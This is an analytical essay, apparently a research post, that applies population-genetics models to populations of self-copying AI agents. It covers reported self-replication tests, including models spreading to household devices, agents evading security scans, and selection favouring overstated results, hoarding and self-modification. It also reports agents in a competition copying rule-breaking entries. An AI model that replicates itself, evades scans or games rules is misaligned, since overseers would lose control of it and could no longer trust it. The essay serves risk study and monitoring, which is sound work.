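OpenAI's mathematical search shows that the number of instances can differ greatly from the number that matters for selection. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents working on several problems, with about 10,000 agents running at once in the group that found the solution. Lo and Zhao use the search as an example and say that it resembles evolution, because the system generated many variants, kept promising ones and passed on useful information.

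All of these agents ran on the same internal model, and OpenAI moved them to a further trained version when one became available during the search. The 10,000 instances therefore had the same weights and counted as one individual for any trait encoded in those weights. The newer version inherited from the older one, but selection among the agents could not have favoured one set of weights over another.

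The mathematical approaches were closer to a population. OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to explore different ideas. But its staff also decided which ideas to spread. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, OpenAI took agents off other problems and put the Euler solution into their prompts. Later, it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to other groups.

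For an idea that spread this way, the relevant number is how many groups could independently contribute to the next round of prompts. If OpenAI had drawn the next prompts from two of 20 groups, *Ne* for the ideas would have been about 2. Ten times as many agents in each group would have produced more ideas, but *Ne* would still have been about 2.

The search solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. It didn't need thousands of independent lineages to make up for bad luck, because it relied on people and models that could recognise a good idea the first time it appeared. But the number of agents isn't evidence that natural selection could act effectively on their values. Deffner and colleagues stress that each trait in a population can have its own *Ne*, depending on how it passes between individuals.

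### How long a useful mutation takes to arrive

Selection also needs variants to work on. Let *m* be the chance that a new copy carries a useful mutation. A population of *N* agents produces *N* × *m* of them per generation, and if selection dominates drift and *Ne* equals *N*, each has a chance of about 2*s* of taking over. The average wait for one that succeeds is therefore about:

1/(2*s* *N* *m*) generations

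With 10,000 agents and one useful mutation per million copies, a useful mutation appears every 100 generations on average. If each gives an advantage of 1 percent, only one in 50 survives, so the wait for a successful one is about 5,000 generations. Either a 10 percent advantage or a population of 100,000 would cut the wait to about 500 generations.

More instances don't help if they all come from a few parents. When *Ne* is smaller than *N*, each mutation's chance of fixation falls to 2*s* *Ne*/*N*, and the wait becomes 1/(2*s* *Ne* *m*). *N* cancels out because a larger population produces more mutations, but each is proportionally less likely to spread. These approximations fail when *Ne* is so small that drift dominates. For 10,000 agents restarted from ten parents, the fixation formula gives a wait of about 900,000 generations, close to the million that a neutral mutation with the same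 *m* would take.

Directed variation can greatly shorten these waits by raising *m*. If a language model proposes changes and one in 100 is useful, an effective population of 100 that tries one change per copy will produce, on average, one useful variant per generation. With an advantage of 10 percent, one of these variants will survive chance loss and spread through the population about every five or six generations. Directed variation therefore reduces the number of agents needed to supply useful variants, but does not change the *Ne* × *s* rule.

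### Competition between clones

The waiting time is also calculated as if one successful variant finishes spreading before the next begins. In large populations of clones, several variants may spread at once in different lineages. An agent that inherits everything from one parent can't combine variants from different lineages, so the variants compete. Biologists call this clonal interference, and Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski published the standard mathematical treatment in 1998.

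For example, suppose lineage A finds a cheaper way to use its tools and leaves 5 percent more copies than ordinary agents. While A is spreading, lineage B finds a better way to win customers and leaves 8 percent more copies than ordinary agents. B then grows relative to A by almost 3 percent per generation and eventually replaces it. A's improvement is lost, even though it had already survived the early period when it was most at risk of dying out.

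How often useful mutations compete with each other depends on how many new successful variants arise during a sweep. With a 1 percent advantage and one useful mutation per million copies, Smith and colleagues' sweep times give an expected number of about 0.2 in a population of 10,000 and about 39 in a population of a million. The larger population produces a hundred times as many useful mutations, but it can't evolve a hundred times as fast because most of them lose to other useful mutations.

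Desai, Fisher and Murray (2007), in *The speed of evolution and maintenance of variation in asexual populations*, point out that some models of clonal interference ignore the possibility that one lineage accumulates several useful mutations. In the example, A could still win if one of its agents found a second improvement worth 5 percent before B had replaced the lineage, because the two together are worth 10.25 percent, more than B's 8 percent. The outcome then depends on which lineage collects the best combination, and a large lineage has more chances to do so.

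Agents that exchange parts of their code can avoid much of this competition, because B can copy A's method of using tools. A larger population therefore helps more when lineages exchange code freely than when each copy takes all its files from one parent.

### Values that drift and values that ride along

Much of the concern about selection among AI agents involves their values and dispositions, such as honesty or willingness to accept shutdown. The same formulas apply to these, with *s* measuring how much a disposition affects copying, regardless of how much it matters to people. A tendency to be rude to strangers might not affect copying at all, while a tendency to overstate results might increase it by winning a few more customers.

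A disposition drifts if its effect on copying is much smaller than 1/(2*Ne*). An exactly neutral variant that starts in a single agent has a 1/*N* chance of taking over, and *N* × *m* such variants appear per generation, where *m* is now the rate of neutral mutations. Multiplying the two cancels *N*, so a neutral variant takes over about once every 1/*m* generations, however large the population is. If one copy in 1,000 loses a courtesy from its instructions and nothing restores it, the courtesy should disappear from the whole population after roughly 1,000 generations, plus the time the loss takes to spread.

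In 1973 the geneticist Tomoko Ohta extended this kind of reasoning to slightly harmful mutations. Selection removes them from large populations, but they can spread to every member of a small one by chance. A disposition that people value in AI agents may slightly reduce copying, in which case selection would tend to remove it from a large population.

Suppose that honest agents leave 0.1 percent fewer copies than agents that overstate their results, and that rare mutations change one type into the other equally often in both directions. With an effective population size of 100, drift dominates, and over a very long time the population would be honest about 45 percent of the time. With an effective size of 10,000, selection dominates, and the population would be honest about one five-hundred-millionth of the time. A small effective population keeps a tiny commercial disadvantage from deciding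 the outcome, but it doesn't protect honesty, because drift can also eliminate it.

In clones, a disposition can also spread because it happens to be in the same agent as something useful, which biologists call hitchhiking. Suppose one agent in 1,000 hoards server time, and that hoarding doesn't affect how many copies an agent leaves. If a tool that gives a 5 percent advantage first appears in one of these hoarders and spreads to the whole population by descent, every agent ends up hoarding. A large population doesn't prevent this, because every agent still descends from the one that first had the tool.

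Even a disposition that reduces copying can spread if it is passed on with a useful tool. If hoarding lowers an agent's copying rate by 1 percent and the tool raises it by 5 percent, agents with both have a net advantage of about 4 percent. Their lineage has about an 8 percent chance of surviving the early generations, compared with about 10 percent for agents with the tool alone. Agents can break the link by sharing the tool without the hoarding, and developers can break it by reinstalling the approved instructions in every copy.

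Bad values are no more likely to hitchhike than equally common good ones. If one agent in 1,000 hoards, about one sweep in 1,000 will start in a hoarder, and the other 999 will tend to eliminate hoarding. But some dispositions make useful changes more likely, so they will hitchhike more often than their frequency suggests. If 1 percent of agents rewrite their own code ten times as often as the rest, and their edits are equally good, about 9 percent of useful changes will arise in them. A willingness to modify oneself could therefore spread even if it had no direct effect on copying.

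The Parameter Golf competition, in which many participants used AI agents to write their entries, is a partial example. OpenAI, which ran the competition, reports in *What Parameter Golf taught us* that many entries were small changes to existing top scorers, so good ideas spread quickly. When entries that broke the guidelines got unusually high scores, other agents sometimes copied them and built on the same invalid approach. The rule-breaking seems to have produced the high scores, so this was closer to direct selection for a bad trait than to hitchhiking. But copying whole entries from a few leaders also allows hitchhiking, because any unrelated quirk in a leader's code is copied too.

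### Estimating *Ne* and *s* from lineage records

Anyone who runs a large population of agents could measure these quantities instead of guessing them. They would need to record each agent's parent, the version of each heritable part it received, and who or what decided whether to copy or delete it.

The simplest estimate of *Ne* comes from counting how many copies each agent left. If the average is *k* and the population may be growing, the formula that Deffner and colleagues give for the chance that two agents share a parent leads to:

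*Ne* = (*kN* − 1)/(*k* − 1 + σ²/*k*)

*The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* gives two examples in which ten parents leave 75 offspring. If half the parents leave ten each and the other half leave five each, *Ne* is 10.1. If one parent leaves 50, another leaves 25 and the rest leave none, *Ne* is 1.8.

This count can badly overestimate *Ne* when agents are copied or shut down together. For example, ten firms might each have 100 agents that are all alike within the firm. If five firms double their agents and the other five close, every agent leaves either two copies or none. The variance is then 1, and the formula for constant populations gives an *Ne* of 999. But there were only ten independent events, one per firm, and counting firms instead of agents gives an *Ne* of 9.

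An operator could estimate the effective population size, *Ne*, by adding a meaningless label to the inherited files of a random half of the lineages and tracking the label's share of the population. The estimate would reflect any groups of agents that tend to succeed or fail together, even if nobody had identified those groups in advance. Under drift, a share *x* changes with a variance of *x*(1 − *x*)/*Ne* per generation. If the label starts at 50 percent and its share typically moves by 5 percentage points in a generation, *Ne* is 0.25/0.0025, or about 100. Among 10,000 independent agents, the share would typically move by only half a point.

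To estimate *s*, the operator can track a variant's odds, meaning the number of agents with it divided by the number without it. Under steady selection, the odds grow by a factor of 1 + *s* per generation. If a variant grows from 10 to 20 percent of the population in ten generations, its odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, which implies an *s* of about 0.08.

The credibility of that estimate depends on the effective population size (*Ne*). If *Ne* is 1,000, drift alone would typically move the share by 3.6 percentage points over the ten generations, so a rise of 10 points would be surprising without selection. If *Ne* is 100, drift would typically move the share by 11 points, so the same rise would not be evidence of selection.

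A disposition can also spread by hitchhiking on a useful one, so a rising share doesn't show that the disposition itself is useful. To test that, the operator would have to install the disposition in a random half of otherwise identical agents and compare how many copies the two halves leave. If the agents reproduce independently and the variance in copies per agent is 1, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent advantage within one generation requires about 1,600 agents in each half. Detecting a 1 percent advantage requires about 160,000 in each half, even though a population of 10,000 is large enough for selection to act on it. In a short test, operators could therefore miss an advantage that would reshape their population over many generations.

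## How short generations must be compared with changes in the environment

In a population of 10,000 independently reproducing agents, a 1 percent advantage is large enough for selection to outweigh chance, but a variant with that advantage still takes many generations to spread. Selection spreads the variant only while the environment favours it, so how far it spreads depends on how fast the environment changes and how quickly agents can launch working copies of themselves.

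### How long a sweep takes

A new variant in a population of *N* agents starts with odds of 1 to *N* − 1, and steady selection multiplies the odds by 1 + *s* per generation. When only one agent still lacks the variant, the odds are *N* − 1 to 1, so they have grown by a factor of about *N*². That takes about:

2 ln(*N*) / ln(1 + *s*) generations

Population size *N* affects the length of a sweep much less than the advantage *s* does, because the length grows only with the logarithm of *N*. With a 1 percent advantage, a sweep takes about 1,850 generations among 10,000 agents and about 2,780 among a million. For small advantages, the formula is nearly the same as the (2/*s*) ln *N* in *The Accumulation of Beneficial Mutations and Convergence to a Poisson Process* (2024).

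The following times are for 10,000 agents.

| Advantage (*s*) | Generations | One-hour generations | One-day generations | One-month generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,850 | 77 days | 5 years | 154 years |
| 10% | about 190 | 8 days | 6 months | 16 years |
| 100% (twice as many copies) | about 27 | 27 hours | 27 days | 2 years |

These figures are somewhat too high for variants that start in a single agent. Most such variants die out early, and the few that survive usually do so because they happened to spread quickly at first. On average, a surviving variant with a 1 percent advantage spreads as if it had started in about 50 agents. *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (2026) calls this an initial jump. The end of a sweep is also quicker than the formula implies, because the last few agents without the variant can disappear by chance.

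A formula in *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* (2007) accounts for both effects and gives about 1,175 generations instead of 1,850. With a 10 percent advantage, the correction is smaller, from about 190 generations to about 165. *An accurate model for genetic hitch-hiking* (2007) likewise finds that the simple formula works well under strong selection but poorly under weak selection.

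A variant can change how a population behaves long before every agent has it. According to *Beneficial mutation-selection balance and the effect of linkage on positive selection*, a variant that has escaped early loss needs about ln(*Ns*)/*s* generations to make up a large fraction of the population. With 10,000 agents (*N*) and a 1 percent advantage (*s*), that is about 460 generations.

### What happens when the environment changes first

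Suppose one agent in 10,000 has instructions that give it a 1 percent advantage on an online marketplace. If the marketplace changes its rules after 100 generations, fewer than three agents in 10,000 will have the instructions by then, compared with about 94 percent if it changes its rules after 1,200 generations.

The later spread of the instructions depends on whether the change in the environment makes them useless or harmful. If they become useless but do no harm, their share changes at random. A neutral variant's chance of taking over equals its current share, so instructions that have reached 94 percent of agents will probably still spread to the rest. If they become harmful, the ratio of agents with the instructions to agents without them falls. A 1 percent advantage followed by an equally strong disadvantage for the same number of generations returns this ratio to its starting value.

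A short period of strong selection can leave a trait common long after it stops being useful, if the later selection against it is weak. A variant with a 10 percent advantage can go from one agent in 10,000 to 78 percent of the population in 110 generations. If its carriers then make 1 percent fewer copies than other agents, it will take more than 1,000 generations to fall back to one in 10,000.

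A completed sweep is harder to undo, because no agent with the old variant remains. Selection can't bring the old variant back until a mutation recreates it or somebody reinstalls it from a backup.

When reversals are frequent, selection favours versatile agents over specialists. Suppose a specialist leaves 20 percent more copies than its rivals in one generation and 20 percent fewer in the next. Its average advantage is zero, but the ratio of its numbers to theirs falls by 4 percent every two generations (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). An agent that did equally well under both conditions would gradually replace it, as would one that could tell which condition it was in and adjust.

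### Moving targets and sudden shocks

Many environmental changes are gradual. In 1995, the biologists Reinhard Bürger and Michael Lynch analysed a population whose best trait value keeps moving in one direction. The population's average follows this value with a lag. If the best value moves too fast, the lag grows until the population can no longer replace itself.

If selection closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the average value and the best one in each generation, the lag settles at the distance the best value moves per generation divided by that fraction. Suppose agents sell a routine service, the best price falls by 0.1 cents per generation, and selection closes 4 percent of the gap between the average price and the best one per generation. The agents will charge about 2.5 cents too much on average.

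The growth a population loses by lagging behind the best price is proportional to the square of the gap. Suppose a population that charged the best price would grow by 10 percent per generation, and that a gap of 1 cent reduces growth by 0.5 percent. A gap of 2.5 cents then reduces growth by about 3 percent, so the population still grows, but a gap of 4.4 cents stops growth entirely. The best price can therefore fall by at most about 0.17 cents per generation without the population shrinking. That is 4.2 cents a day if a generation lasts an hour, but only 0.17 cents a day if it lasts a day.

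The 4 percent is uncertain because how much of the gap selection closes depends on the heritable variation in price. If all agents charge the same price, selection can't close any of the gap.

Also in 1995, Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt asked when evolution can save a population from a sudden change that would otherwise drive it extinct. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. After the change, the population shrinks while the individuals that can cope become more common. The population survives if these individuals multiply before it becomes so small that it dies out by chance.

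For example, suppose a hosting company changes its rules, so that ordinary agents leave 0.9 copies each on average. Ten agents in a population of 10,000 have a trait that lets them leave 1.1. The population falls for about 35 generations, to around 530 agents, and returns to 10,000 after about 72. The chance that all ten lines die out early, preventing recovery, is about 14 percent. If no agent had the trait at the start, the population would disappear after roughly 90 generations unless a mutation supplied it in time. With one such mutation per million copies, the chance of rescue would be less than 2 percent.

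Calendar time matters because another shock may come before the population has recovered. Suppose the company introduces a second, unrelated rule when 530 agents are left, and surviving it requires another trait that one agent in 1,000 has. There is only about a 41 percent chance that any of the 530 has it, whereas the original 10,000 would almost certainly have included several. Two changes in quick succession are therefore much more dangerous to a population than the same two far apart.

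### What sets an agent's generation time

Moving files usually takes only a small part of a generation. A 1-terabyte weight file takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second, and an instruction file takes less than a second. Cybersecurity experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious, and that a large model needs a lot of hardware to run.

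An agent that supports itself has to earn the money for that hardware. If renting a server takes $300 and the agent earns $50 a day after expenses, that takes six days. Doubling the speed of the network connection would shorten the generation by about an hour, or less than 1 percent. If the child model needed its own training, the generation could take much longer.

Agents can avoid copying weights by paying for access to a model that a company hosts. A new agent then needs only instructions and an account, so a generation could last minutes. But the company could close all the accounts at once, and thousands of agents might count as a single independently reproducing agent when it makes decisions like that.

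Generations also lengthen when the hardware is full and new agents have to wait for old ones to stop. If 5 percent of agents stop each day and agents make copies at a steady rate throughout their lives, parents are on average about 20 days old when a copy starts, so a generation lasts about 20 days even if copying takes a minute. At that pace, a variant with a 1 percent advantage takes about a century to sweep through the population.

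Generations can therefore last minutes, as Hendrycks describes, only while the population has room to grow. If there is room for a million agents, a population that starts with one fills it in 20 doublings. Over 20 generations, an advantage of 1 percent per generation improves a variant's odds by just 22 percent, and an advantage of 10 percent improves them about sevenfold. Most of the selection in a long-lived population would have to happen after growth had stopped and generations had become longer.

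Shorter generations also don't speed up selection if they shrink the advantage per generation. Suppose some event shuts down 1 percent of ordinary agents each day, and a variant avoids it. With one-day generations, *s* is about 0.01 and a sweep takes five years. With one-hour generations, *s* is only about 0.0004, so a sweep takes 24 times as many generations and still lasts five years. The variant also needs a larger effective population, about 12,000 instead of 500, to be ten times as likely as a neutral one to take over. Faster copying speeds up selection only for traits whose benefit comes with each copy, such as needing less money to start one.

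### What tests of unaided copying have found

If an AI system can't reproduce without people, people set its generation time. Researchers have therefore tested whether models can copy themselves unaided, though most tests leave out the slow parts of a generation.

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of tests covering four abilities: obtaining resources, copying out model weights, installing a model on new hardware and keeping it running. The five models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many component tasks and were improving rapidly. The British government's AI Security Institute notes that RepliBench tests the components separately rather than the whole process. An agent that does each of ten steps correctly 90 percent of the time will complete all ten in about 35 percent of attempts, if the errors are independent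 and it can't retry.

The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* compared RepliBench with a more positive study by Pan and colleagues and judged the evidence conflicting. Neither study showed a model copying itself over a sustained period without human help while facing realistic obstacles, such as acquiring resources. This gap matters for generation time because acquiring resources is probably the slowest step in replication.

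Tests published in 2026 have come closer to covering the whole process of replication. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that three successive copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes on machines that the researchers provided. At about 54 minutes per generation, a variant with a 1 percent advantage would take 69 days to sweep through the population, but agents that had to find or pay for their own machines would need longer.

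In October, Anthropic published its own tests in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Zhou and Freeman concluded that, within months, small models might be able to spread by themselves to cheap household devices that connect to the internet, such as off-brand TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers in a weight file) could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

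The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the tests showed no self-replication and that the set-up was designed to succeed.

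Kurtzer has a point about lineages, because a copy that can't run the model that made it can't make the next copy by itself. The trials therefore don't show how long a generation would last in a population without outside support. They do show that the model could carry out a long series of steps fairly reliably, which RepliBench did not test.

Zhou and Freeman suggest that replicators on such devices might take days to double in number. In another of their experiments, a model with 26 billion parameters ran across 15 TV boxes at 0.39 tokens per second. If making one copy took 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, the model would take about three days to write them at that speed, and each new agent would need 15 more boxes.

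If such a population doubled every three days and each doubling counted as a generation, one agent could become 10,000 in 40 days. A variant with a 10 percent advantage would take 19 months to sweep through the population, and one with a 1 percent advantage would take 15 years. So the population could become a serious security problem long before weak selection noticeably changed it.

### How fast the AI environment changes

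METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The growth of these time horizons is a rough measure of how fast the environment is changing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length here measures difficulty, and that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

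For a variant with a 1 percent advantage to complete a sweep among 10,000 agents in 3.6 months (about 2,630 hours), a generation could last at most about 1.4 hours. The limit rises to 2.2 hours with the formula that allows for lucky starts, and to nearly six hours if a variant that has escaped early loss only needs to become common. Agents that spend days earning money for each copy would be too slow under all three limits. With a 10 percent advantage, a generation could last about 14 hours, and with a 100 percent advantage about four days.

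The next table shows how common a variant would become in 3.6 months if it started in one of 10,000 agents and chance didn't eliminate it.

| Generation time | 1% advantage | 10% advantage | 100% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One day | 0.03% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| One week | 0.01% | 0.04% | 84% |
| One month | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A 10 percent change would move the 1.4-hour limit by less than ten minutes. But progress may be speeding up. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating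 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a METR finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time fell by half, the 1.4-hour limit would fall to about 40 minutes.

A doubling of time horizons matters to selection only if it changes which agents leave more copies. An instruction to stop and check every calculation might help an agent that runs on an error-prone model but waste time and money if the agent runs on a more reliable one. A tendency to choose the cheapest server would probably help with either model.

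New models can end selection on some traits. Air and colleagues list release dates for three Claude models and three GPT models in 2025 and 2026, with gaps of three to six months within each family. Across the industry, new models arrive more often. METR added measurements of new models to its page on ten dates between August 2025 and May 2026, about one a month, and it doesn't measure every release. If operators move all their agents to a new weight file every three months, selection among variants of the old weights ends after about 90 generations of one day each.

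Traits in instructions and memory files can persist when an agent moves to a new model. That gives selection more time to act on them, as long as they have similar effects on the new model.

Security patches can come faster than new models. Microsoft issues its regular security updates monthly. With one-hour generations, a variant with a 1 percent advantage can grow from one agent in 10,000 to about one in eight in a month. But a variant that evades a strict security scan can have a far larger advantage. Evasive agents that were 50 times as likely as ordinary ones to survive each scan would complete a sweep in about five generations, if they multiplied fast enough to replace the losses. Monthly updates would be too slow to interrupt this even if a generation lasted several days. A patch that blocks that method of evasion removes the advantage, but a new method can start another sweep.

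Redesign can keep up with a changing environment even when generations are much longer, because Lo and Zhao's agent-directed population needed only about six generations to adapt. Six generations of just over two weeks each fit into 3.6 months.

Selection also has far more time to act on traits that remain useful through all these changes. An agent that starts a copy whenever it has the resources may leave more copies than a cautious agent, whichever model it runs on and whatever the latest patch blocks. If that habit gave a steady 10 percent advantage, it could sweep through a population of 10,000 agents in about six months with one-day generations, even if two new models came out in the meantime. With a 1 percent advantage, it would take about five years. Rapid progress in AI therefore protects more against selection for specialised tricks than against selection for a general tendency to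 make copies.

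## How faithfully traits must be inherited, and how much they must vary

A habit can't spread by descent unless copies inherit it, even if it helps agents under every model and patch. Copying fidelity, which is how closely a copy matches its parent, differs from heritability, which is the share of the variation among agents that comes from inherited differences.

Suppose 10,000 agents run from identical files, and some earn more than others because they happened to get better jobs. Fidelity is perfect, but heritability is zero, because none of the variation in earnings comes from the files. An operator who copied only the top earners would not raise the next generation's earnings. Conversely, when the company in the earlier example cut every new copy's spending by 8 points, no copy matched its parent, but heritability could still be as high as 1.

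Heritability also depends on circumstances. If agents with different instructions all do the same kind of job, most of the variation in their results may come from the instructions. Heritability falls when the same agents do very different jobs, even though their files haven't changed.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula:

R = h²S

*S* is how far the parents' average is above the population's average, counting each parent once for every copy it leaves. *R* is how far the copies' average is above that same population average, and *h*² is the heritability. In the Price equation example with five agents, *S* was 8 points and copies inherited half of their parent's difference from the average, so *R* was 4 points.

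When only the top 38 percent of agents leave copies, these parents average about one standard deviation above the population's mean. (A standard deviation measures how widely agents typically differ from the average.) With a heritability of 0.5, the next generation's average rises by half a standard deviation. With a heritability of 0.05, it rises by only a twentieth of one, so the same selection would take about ten times as many generations to produce the same change.

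Broad-sense heritability, the share of variation due to all inherited differences, is the right measure for clones because a clone inherits every combination of traits intact. Cattle breeders use narrow-sense heritability, which counts only the gene effects that add together, because each calf gets a random half of each parent's genes and useful combinations often break up. For example, a budgeting tool might help only AI agents whose instructions tell them to compare prices. An exact copy of an agent with both gets the full benefit. If agents took tools from one parent and instructions from another, many would get only one of the two, and broad-sense heritability would overstate how much selection could achieve.

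Selection among clones also uses up the variation it needs. Suppose a trait roughly follows a bell curve, its heritability starts at 0.5, copying is exact, and the top 38 percent leave all the copies in every generation. The average then rises by 0.5 of the original standard deviation in the first generation, 0.36 in the second, 0.28 in the third and 0.19 in the fifth. To keep up the initial pace, new heritable changes would have to alter each copy by about 0.4 standard deviations, up or down. That is a lot of change per copy, and most random changes to a working file make it worse.

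### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how high the copying error rate can be before a population loses its best version. In the simplest case, one version of a file leaves *A* times as many copies as any other, and any copying error produces an inferior version. *Quasispecies Made Simple* explains that above a certain error rate, the best version disappears or persists only because later errors recreate it.

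If the copying process gets each token wrong with probability ε, a file of *L* tokens comes out perfect with probability (1 − ε)^*L*. The best version can persist only if its advantage makes up for its spoiled copies:

*A*(1 − ε)^*L* > 1

When errors are rare, this is nearly the same as:

ε*L* < ln *A*

The left side is the average number of errors per copy, so that average must stay below the logarithm of the best version's advantage. *On the behavior of the leading eigenvalue of Eigen's evolutionary matrices* (2014) gives the exact limit, a minimum accuracy per symbol of (1/*A*)^(1/*L*). The limits below are for a 2,000-token instruction file.

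| Copies left, relative to other versions (*A*) | Errors tolerated per copy | Errors tolerated per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.48 |
| 1.01 | 0.010 | 0.05 |

With an advantage of 1.5, the file tolerates about 2 errors per 10,000 tokens. At that rate, a third of its copies contain at least one error.

*Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* points out that at a fixed error rate, the advantage a file needs over its rivals grows exponentially with its length. At 2 errors per 10,000 tokens, a 20,000-token file would have to leave about 55 times as many copies as its rivals.

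This was a serious problem for theories of the origin of life. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014), in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, note that an error rate of 1 percent limits a molecule to about 100 units, enough to encode a protein of only 33 amino acids. But many changes do no harm, and allowing for them raised the tolerable error rate from 3.3 to 5.3 percent for one RNA molecule that acts as an enzyme and from 4.2 to 14.4 percent for another.

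Instructions written in ordinary language probably tolerate many changes too, since replacing "large" with "big" rarely matters. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* gives a formula in which only harmful errors count towards the limit. If 90 percent of token errors are harmless, the 2,000-token file tolerates about 20 errors per 10,000 tokens instead of 2.

Selection can maintain a single habit with even less accurate copying than a whole file requires. If a 20-token line makes an agent thrifty, an error rate of 2 per 10,000 tokens damages the line in only 0.4 percent of copies. In a large population, selection can then maintain the line if its advantage is above about 0.4 percent, even if the rest of the file changes completely.

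### How accurately agents copy text

When an agent duplicates a file with an ordinary computer command, errors are so rare that the threshold has no practical effect. The threshold matters when a language model writes the file out token by token, though strong models copy accurately in most cases. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models copy random text almost flawlessly but often stop too early or too late on long runs of the same letter, which few instruction files contain. Models usually find their place by matching what they have just written to the same passage in the original, which doesn't work if many passages look alike.

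Smaller models make more copying mistakes. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, tested how well models with 4 to 8 billion parameters copied contracts, scientific articles, code and random keys. The models tended either to replace a token with a plausible but wrong one or to continue past the end of the passage. A plausible substitute is more likely than a random one to produce instructions that still work but do something slightly different, which is the kind of variation selection can build on.

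*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that the chance of copying a file perfectly shrinks roughly exponentially with its length. At one error per 10,000 tokens, 82 percent of copies of a 2,000-token file are perfect, but only 37 percent of copies of a 10,000-token file are.

Rewriting is far less faithful than copying. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into categories and merging it again. After 20 edits, the three strongest models had corrupted 25 percent of the content on average, or about 1.4 percent per edit. If an agent rewrote its instructions for each copy and damaged 1.4 percent of the tokens, a 2,000-token file would suffer about 29 errors per copy, roughly 70 times the limit for an advantage of 1.5.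 This comparison is rough because the scores measure content rather than tokens, and newer models may do better. The results also varied by subject. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models made practically no lasting errors, so an agent's tools might be rewritten more faithfully than its notes.

The same agent can therefore be far below or far above the threshold, depending on whether it copies its instructions for its successor or summarises them.

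### Mutational meltdown

A small population of clones can lose its best version even when the error rate is below Eigen's threshold. Sooner or later, by chance, none of the agents without harmful errors leaves a perfect copy. Clones can't easily recreate the lost version, so agents with one error become the best available, until the population loses them too. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet.

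*The Mutational Meltdown in Asexual Populations* (Lynch, Burger and colleagues, 1993) showed how the ratchet can drive a population extinct. At first, individuals are nearly identical, so selection removes few harmful mutations and they build up quickly. As individuals differ more, selection removes more of them, and the rest accumulate at a slower, steady pace. Once the average individual leaves fewer than one surviving offspring, the population shrinks. Drift then becomes stronger, so harmful mutations accumulate faster and the population shrinks further.

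In simulations by Lynch and colleagues, each newborn had one new harmful mutation on average, and each mutation reduced an individual's survival by 2.5 percent. Increasing population size 64-fold, from 32 to 2,048, extended the population's survival time by only about 50 percent. But with fewer than about one harmful mutation per ten newborns, they expected survival time to grow in proportion to population size.

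A condition in Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, indicates when the ratchet starts to turn quickly. In a population of *N* clones that gain *U* harmful mutations per copy, each of which reduces reproduction by a fraction *d*, the expected number without any harmful mutation settles at:

*N* exp(−*U*(1 − *d*)/*d*)

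The class of agents with the fewest faults is likely to disappear soon if its expected size is below 1. In a population of 1,000 where each fault reduces copying by 2.5 percent, about 20 agents are expected to be faultless if one new fault arises per ten copies, but only 0.4 if one arises per five. If each faultless agent would leave two surviving copies, the population starts to shrink once agents average about 27 faults.

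Faults of intermediate severity lead to extinction soonest, because selection quickly removes agents with severe faults, and slight faults can accumulate in large numbers without doing much damage.

Some biologists doubt that harmful mutations are the main danger to small populations. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* describes a "mutational drought", in which a shrinking population produces too few useful mutations to keep up with its environment. Agents that design their own improvements would be less vulnerable to this shortage.

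AI agents can also reverse the ratchet by restoring a clean backup, which most organisms can't do. Agents from two lineages with different faults can exchange files to replace the damaged ones. Meltdown is mainly a risk for isolated lineages that keep rewriting their own files and don't save the originals.

### The limit that drift sets on fidelity

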